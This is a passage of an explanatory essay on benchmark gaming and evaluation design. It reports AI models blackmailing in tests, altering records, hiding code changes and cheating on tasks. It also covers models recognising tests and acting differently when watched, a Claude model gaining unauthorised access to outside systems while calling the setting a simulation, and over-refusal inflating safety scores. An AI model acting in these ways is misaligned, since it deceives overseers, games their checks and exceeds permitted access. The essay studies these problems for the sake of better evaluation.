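Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

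A shorter Anthropic post of the same name, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The later models' perfect scores are weaker evidence of a changed disposition than they appear, because those models may have read accounts of the famous blackmail scenario in pretraining, and a model can avoid blackmail in a scenario it has read about without having changed much. In new simulations that Anthropic published after this progress, agents still altered records and hid a change to code, among other failures. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the simulations show that such conduct occurs but don't measure how common it is.

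### Fixes that had to work on several benchmarks

Anthropic's experiments concerned one family of misconduct. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), studied ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. They had AI agents propose training methods for small open models and improve them over many attempts. For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks whose test questions they could not see. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

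share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before).

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so an agent scored zero if its method failed to improve even one benchmark.

The fixes worked on evaluations they did not target. For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on an additional benchmark hidden from the agents. Some of these benchmarks were close to the targeted ones, such as unseen games from the same collection, while others were quite different. The selected methods also did better in nearly all comparisons on Petri, a system in which an AI auditor invents a new scenario and talks to the model over several turns. Most of the gains also appeared when the researchers applied the methods to larger models.

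When agents targeted a single benchmark, by contrast, the gains mostly did not carry over to similar tests. One group worked only on a test of prompt injection, in which a model should ignore instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other prompt injection tests, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). The researchers then gave three benchmarks for harmful requests to separate teams, one each. All three teams raised their scores on their own benchmarks, but the average change on the tests they had not seen was close to zero.

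This is better evidence for breadth than the instruction-following studies provide, because the agents worked in much the same way whether they had one target or several. It also suggests that requiring improvement on several tests can prevent some narrow fixes before anyone runs a held-out test.

Even with several targets, the benchmark score eventually rose faster than behaviour improved. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7 on Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking scored 2.5, and the top-ranked method scored 2.1. For deception, the middle method did slightly better than the top-ranked one. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each failure, so they can't say whether further optimisation really stops helping.

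A model can also score higher on safety tests by refusing too much. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring version scored more than twice as high as the best version the researchers accepted. They rejected the higher-scoring version because its disposition had changed in an unwanted way, making it less willing to help with harmless requests. A safety test therefore needs a matching test of ordinary helpfulness.

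The same run rejected versions that showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the original model. The accepted version still improved on all ten kinds of failure, so a visible rise in awareness does not explain its gains. But Petri is a weaker check here because the run used it as its target. A judge reading conversations can also miss awareness that a model doesn't express. The researchers did not test whether their fixes would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

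### What models recognise without saying so

Unexpressed awareness of being tested seems to be common. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in the activations of six open models. They took the average difference between activations on prompts that announced a real user and prompts that announced an AI evaluator. They used the resulting direction in activation space to sort real chatbot requests from questions in an honesty benchmark.

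At each model's best layer, the direction correctly ordered a random pair of requests, one from each source, more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a separate model, acting as judge, found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of the answers to the honesty questions. Whether a prompt looked like a test internally was also a weak predictor of whether the model would mention testing. In Olmo 3, the internal distinction was already present after pretraining and became clearer after supervised fine-tuning.

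These results show that a low rate of comments such as "this may be a test" is poor evidence that a model can't tell benchmark questions from chat requests. They don't show that the models were hiding a belief that they were being tested, because the two kinds of prompt differ in wording and subject, and a model can detect those differences without concluding anything about who is asking.

Developers report much the same of their own systems in *system cards*, which they publish to document a model's testing. In a card from June 2026, Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions testing significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. According to the passage of its card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that model mentioned testing less than its predecessor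 but could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

A model's awareness that it is being evaluated matters for a safety score only if it changes what the model does. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports internal evidence linking awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little idea of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to adjust the safety results.

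Models that recognise a test may even behave worse in it. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respected warnings when acting as agents, and compared the results with the models' conduct in similar real cases from Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and at most 23.5% of the real ones.

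The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain part of the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because ignoring a planted warning then looked like the right answer. The test and real cases matched only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The test was therefore useful for ranking models, even though it underestimated how well they behaved.

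An informal experiment from the same month found the more familiar effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task where they could cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Rate of cheating | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

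The newer model cheated 46 points less than the older one with the line announcing a test and 23 points less without it, so by this comparison about half of the improvement remained. The true share in real use could be smaller, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the line. The result also comes from a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

### Whether dispositions have changed

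The best evidence that safety training can change a model's disposition comes from several results together. Anti-scheming training improved behaviour in environments that other people had designed, and reduced deception in realistic conversations. Training on advice about users' dilemmas and on stories about good AIs improved behaviour in scenarios that resembled neither. It is hard to see how that material could have taught a model only to recognise a blackmail test.

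*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations linked to test awareness. The model became more willing to cooperate with misuse, but its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Overall, it still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without any suppression. If its better scores had come entirely from recognising tests, suppression should have removed most of its advantage over those models. However, the suppression may have left some test awareness in place, which would weaken this argument.

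This evidence is open to doubt because almost all of it comes from other tests, and some serious misconduct in 2026 came without warning from earlier tests. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. It later disclosed that several Claude models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe.

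These incidents show that a model can behave badly even when it appears to believe it is being tested. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't, and continued the attack. Such a belief can make a model more careful, but it can also serve as an excuse. The belief didn't seem to fully explain the model's behaviour. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

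In simulated versions of the episode, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Additional alignment training also reduced self-serving readings of the evidence on a held-out test, so the improvement may reflect a change in disposition. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, and in the replications they were right. The results can't show whether they would hold back on a real system or mistake it for another test.

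## Evaluation designs that narrow the gap

Better test design can narrow many of the gaps between a score and the ability behind it. Some designs detect a gap, for example by comparing results on public and hidden questions. Others make improving at the skill itself the easiest way to raise the score. Deducting points for wrong answers does this for honesty about uncertainty, because developers can then raise a model's score by training it to abstain when it is unsure. Design can't fully remove the doubts about safety tests, since any scenario a researcher builds is still a test.

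### Private questions

A model can't have memorised questions that its developer never had. In May 2026, Hugging Face added about 30 hours of private recordings to the Open ASR Leaderboard for speech recognition. Two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI, supplied them in 11 collections of scripted and conversational English in several accents. Developers report their own results on the public recordings, and Hugging Face checks these and runs the model on the private ones. It publishes averages, such as one for all conversational speech, but not scores for individual collections, because developers could use those to concentrate on one supplier or accent.

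The private recordings should reduce the advantage of models that learned to reproduce errors in VoxPopuli's transcripts, since the errors depend on the sound of European Parliament recordings. However, both suppliers also sell training data to developers. Hugging Face asked them not to give these recordings to clients, but accepts that similar data could still help their models. Appen (2026) itself lists curating data to resemble a known test as one way developers game leaderboards. Hugging Face limits the problem by giving the two suppliers equal weight in the private average.

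It also leaves the private recordings out of the default ranking. Visitors can include them and see how many places each model moves. This can help people detect a gap, but a developer who wants first place in the default ranking still has an incentive to train for the public recordings.

Testing a commercial model over the internet makes the questions less secret, because they pass through the developer's servers. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, therefore calls the question set it uses for such models "semi-private". It keeps a fully private set for competition entries that run without internet access.

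Every score on a private set also reveals a little information about it. A developer who submits a hundred versions and keeps the best has used the hidden questions to choose a model, even without reading them. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, so developers learn nothing from small improvements due to luck.

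A benchmark score is harder to trust when the developer being tested has access to the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it did. But outsiders could not check, so it was important that Epoch had a separate holdout set that OpenAI could not see.

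### New questions

Benchmark designers can also limit memorisation by regularly replacing the questions. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so users can score a model only on problems published after its training ended. One of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems from about September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones, which suggests that it had trained on some of them. LiveBench, from the same year, covers more subjects, with questions based on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles.

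New test questions do little to prevent a model from practicing the same type of question in training. Most of the CodeForces duplicates in Olmo 3's training data were different problems that the same algorithm solves, and next month's contest may well require that algorithm too. Where suitable practice data exist, training every model on the same data before the test would reduce the advantage of models that had already practiced.

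Replacement also makes scores hard to compare over time, because one batch of questions may be harder than the next. School testing programmes handle this by repeating some old questions in each new test. If pupils do better on the repeated questions, the programme concludes that they have improved. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, point out that if teachers have coached pupils for questions like the repeated ones, the programme mistakes the effect of coaching for ability and builds it into the scale for later years.

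One way to compare the difficulty of two batches of questions is to give both to pupils in another place, where teachers have no reason to prepare for them. This is expensive, other schools have little to gain by taking part, and pupils may not bother with difficult written questions. AI researchers can do something similar much more easily with an old open model whose training ended before any of the questions appeared. The model's ability never changes, so if it scores 50% on one batch and 44% on the next, the second batch is probably harder. Using this drop to adjust recent models' scores assumes that the second batch is harder for them by about the same amount.

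### A practice set and an official set

AILuminate, a December 2024 safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how often a chatbot gives unsafe responses in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. Developers can practice on a public set of 12,000 prompts, but official grades come from a hidden set of the same size.

This arrangement gives developers feedback without using up the official prompts. It also lets them compare scores: a model that does much better on the practice prompts than on the official ones has probably learned something specific to the practice prompts.

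A small difference between practice and official scores is less informative. Training on half of the MuSR mysteries raised Olmo 3's accuracy about equally on both halves, so a practice set and an official set drawn from MuSR would have produced similar scores even if the model had improved only at MuSR mysteries.

### Control benchmarks

To detect this kind of narrow learning, an evaluator can report scores on a parallel test as a control alongside scores on the target benchmark, as Lambert and colleagues did with IFEval-OOD. This adds little work if a suitable parallel test already exists.

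Finding a suitable control is often difficult, as the doubtful controls for MuSR and ZebraLogic showed. A control can also stop working once people pay attention to the result, because developers may start to train for it. Developers who choose their own control can pick one that makes their model look good.

The evaluator also has to decide how much the control score should rise. Soon after No Child Left Behind became law, a panel advised the board that governs NAEP, the American national assessment, on using it to check gains on state tests. The panel thought any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, partly because the two tests differ in format and difficulty. The 1990s reading gains of white fourth-graders in Texas met that standard, although these students gained less than half as much on NAEP as on the state test.

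Koretz and Béguin reject the panel's reasoning because question format rarely matters to what people want to learn from the scores. If a gain disappears when the format changes, that is a reason to doubt the gain, and the change of format doesn't excuse the difference. AI evaluators could avoid this dispute by stating in advance how much transfer they would expect from a real improvement.

### Audit questions inside the test

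A separate school test may also be unavailable when needed, since NAEP is given in only three grades and not every year. Partly for this reason, Koretz and Béguin proposed a *self-monitoring assessment*, which mixes audit questions into the high-stakes test itself. Audit questions measure the same subject but avoid the features that make the rest of the test predictable.

They describe two types of audit item. A *content audit item* covers material that belongs to the subject but that the test normally leaves out. A *style audit item* covers the usual material in an unfamiliar way. If a test always uses right-angled triangles with whole-number sides, a style audit item might give the two short sides as 2 and 3 and ask for the length of the third. There is some evidence that style matters. In a study of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, candidates generally found mathematics questions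 easier when the questions matched others in style as well as content.

The following figures are invented. They show the average percentage of correct answers on a state mathematics test.

| | First year | Third year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 60 | 78 | +18 |
| Audit questions | 55 | 61 | +6 |

The audit questions were 5 points harder at the start, before teachers could have learned what to expect. By the third year the difference had grown to 17 points, so the estimated inflation on the ordinary questions is 17 − 5 = 12 points. The other 6 points of the gain appear on both types of question and are more likely to be real.

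This calculation needs audit questions in the first year, when the designers don't yet know which features of the test will recur or which ones teachers will exploit. Teachers may also come to recognise the audit questions and prepare for them. Koretz and Béguin suggest rotating several sets to make this harder.

Designers could instead wait two years, study the test-preparation books, and write audit questions that avoid the tricks in them. But they would not know how much harder those questions would have been than the other questions before any coaching. In the invented example, they would see only the 17-point difference in the third year. They could still compare schools, and coaching would be a likely explanation if the difference were 25 points in schools with rapidly rising scores and 9 points elsewhere. A longer test could include audit questions from the start and add more later.

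Koretz and Barron had tried a weaker version of the comparison between schools in Kentucky, where the state reused some questions. New mathematics questions were somewhat harder, relative to reused ones, in schools with larger gains, but reading questions showed no such pattern. The new questions resembled the reused ones, so coaching may have helped with both and hidden some of the inflation.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials of purpose-built audit questions, on mathematics tests in three grades where earlier research had found inflation. The audit questions often worked as intended. The difference between scores on audit and ordinary questions was related to school poverty and to whether pupils had scored just below the "proficient" mark the year before. Earlier research had linked both factors to test preparation, and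 schools have an obvious reason to coach pupils who are close to passing. But several comparisons found nothing, and the researchers concluded that the design of audit questions needed more work. Koretz later said that proposals like this one had led to little further research and had not changed how schools test pupils.

Some AI benchmarks use parts of the idea. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult expert-written questions, has a private portion that its makers use to check for overfitting to the public one. MaxxBench's altered coding tasks are close to style audit items, since each one has an original to compare it with. A fuller version would build the contrast into the benchmark. In MMLU, for example, the designers could have scored a random tenth of the questions without the lettered options. That would have exposed much of the newer base models' advantage, which disappeared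 when researchers changed the scoring in this way.

An AI benchmark would need many more audit questions than a school test, because a benchmark score comes from a single model, while a state can average over thousands of pupils. Chance would typically move a model's score by about 11 percentage points on 20 audit questions, compared with about 2 on 500.

Koretz and Béguin also considered making the whole test unpredictable. They thought this impractical because it would require many new questions and make it difficult to link one year's scores to the next. Language models can now help write questions, which reduces the first problem. However, generated questions may have patterns of their own, and another developer can use the same method to generate practice material.

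### Ranking rules that require breadth

Many benchmarks combine tasks into one ranking, and how they combine them affects how much a developer gains from training on a few. Suppose a leaderboard averages ten tasks, each scored out of 100. The leader averages 80 and a rival averages 75, so the rival is 50 points behind in total. If the rival scores 45 on its worst task, training on the answers to that task could add 55 points and put the rival first.

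Under *mean win rate*, a model's score on each task is the share of models that it equals or beats. A jump from 45 to 100 counts no more than one that barely passes the best competitor, so a large improvement on one task can't make up for mediocre results on nine others.

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a given model on to move it into first place. They used results for 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the number for the median model.

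| Ranking rule | MMLU, of 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, of 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks.

The median model is far from first place, and manipulation matters most among the leading models. If the BIG-Bench Hard leaderboard used average scores, about 44 models could reach first place by training on at most five tasks. That number would fall to about 22 under mean win rate and about 15 under pairwise majority. So the rule that best protects the ranking against a typical model may not be the best against a strong one.

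Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort under mean win rate is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. This offers little practical protection, because they found exact solutions for both leaderboards with standard software.

Their calculation assumes that training on a task produces a perfect score on it, which exaggerates what a developer could achieve. It also assumes that the training leaves every other score unchanged, which underestimates the effect of preparation that helps on every task, such as general practice with multiple-choice questions. A ranking rule can't do much about that kind of preparation.

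A drawback of mean win rate is that a model's score depends on which other models are on the list, so adding a competitor can change the score of a model that has not changed. HELM, a collection of language-model evaluations that originally used mean win rate, switched to average scores for its 2025 Capabilities leaderboard, partly for this reason.

Requiring breadth can make training more worthwhile if developers respond by training a wide range of skills, but not if they just add the test questions for 45 subjects to the training data instead of those for 16. The larger number of leaked questions should be easier to detect, though.

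### Hidden tasks of a familiar type

ARC-AGI's designers tried to make memorisation useless as well as keeping questions secret. An ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, people wrote all the tasks, and each follows a different logic. The tasks require only basic knowledge that children typically acquire before the age of four, such as how to recognise objects and do simple arithmetic.

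But the same report warns of new forms of contamination. It argues that leading models' reasoning still depends on how well their training covers the relevant knowledge. If the hidden tasks resemble the public ones closely enough, a model trained on many public tasks and imitations of them can do well on hidden tasks it has never seen.

ARC Prize noticed a sign of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the grids as arrays of numbers and did not mention ARC or explain which colour each number stands for, but the model's reasoning referred to the correct colours. This suggests that ARC tasks were well represented in its training data, though it doesn't show how much they helped or whether Google had trained for the benchmark on purpose. Developers had a motive to do so by then, since OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported ARC-AGI results with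 their models in 2025.

ARC Prize's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, changed the task to small games without instructions. An agent has to explore each game to discover its rules and goal. In early tests, familiarity with other games sometimes hurt the models' play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the two models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and chose their moves accordingly. Performance on the public games also seems to be a limited guide to performance on the hidden ones. One of the leading entrants in the 2026 ARC Prize competition reported that local checks on public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score.

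These are good signs for the design, but they may not last. Developers can study the public games and generate thousands more. If the generated games are varied enough, practicing on them might teach a model to explore unfamiliar environments in general, which would make the training worthwhile. Or it might teach only how to handle small puzzle games on a grid. The hidden games are also small puzzle games on a grid, so scores on them can't show which of these happened.

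### One model with two scores

Even when a test is kept secret, a model's score can depend on the harness around it. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same semi-private set. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with ARC Prize's standard harness, and 99.9% for about $19,000 with an adapter that used features of OpenAI's own service.

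The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model doesn't have to repeat work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. The harness therefore made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

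OpenAI had argued for such a change in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in July 2026. With one setting that retains reasoning and another that condenses conversations, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but the argument is reasonable. Someone who uses the model through OpenAI's service can turn on both settings, so a test that discards the model's reasoning after every move may underestimate how well the model will perform for that person.

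The standard harness is still the better choice for comparing models from different developers. Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with an adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement, but the reports' comparison also credits the model with the gain from the adapter.

Harnesses also affected ARC-AGI-2 results. In December 2025, the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. A system the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per task. Publishing the harness and cost beside each score, as ARC Prize does, lets readers see whether they are comparing models or differences in software and spending.

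### Cost, comparability and trust

The designs differ in what they cost, in how well scores from different years can be compared, and in whom outsiders have to trust.

| Design | Main cost | Comparing scores over time | Whom outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Guarding the questions and running every model | Good while the questions stay secret | The holder, and developers who receive questions during testing |
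| New questions | Writing or collecting them continually | Poor unless someone retests older models | Developers' statements about when training ended |
| Practice and official sets | Two matched sets | Good while the official set stays secret | The holder of the official set |
| Audit questions | Finding predictable features and avoiding them | Good if present from the start | Whoever writes the audit questions |
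| Control benchmark | Low if a suitable one exists | Good until developers target it | Whoever chooses the control |
| Mean win rate | Almost none | Poor, because the list of models changes | Nobody, if all the scores are public |

Secrecy also makes a benchmark's errors harder to find. Outsiders could find the errors in VoxPopuli's transcripts and the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because both benchmarks were public. A private benchmark may contain just as many mistakes, but only its holder can look for them. Publishing old questions after replacing them would let others check the quality of the test, though it would require writing new ones.

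Audit questions are probably the most informative of these designs for detecting a gap, because they can target particular shortcuts and everyone answers them under the same conditions. They are also the least attractive to anyone who wants high scores. Koretz and Béguin note that everyone in a school accountability system has an incentive to maximise gains, while in the short run an audit can only leave reported gains unchanged or reduce them. They concluded that such tests would need either a change of policy or an independent body with no stake in the results. AI developers have much the same incentive when they choose which scores to publish with a new model.
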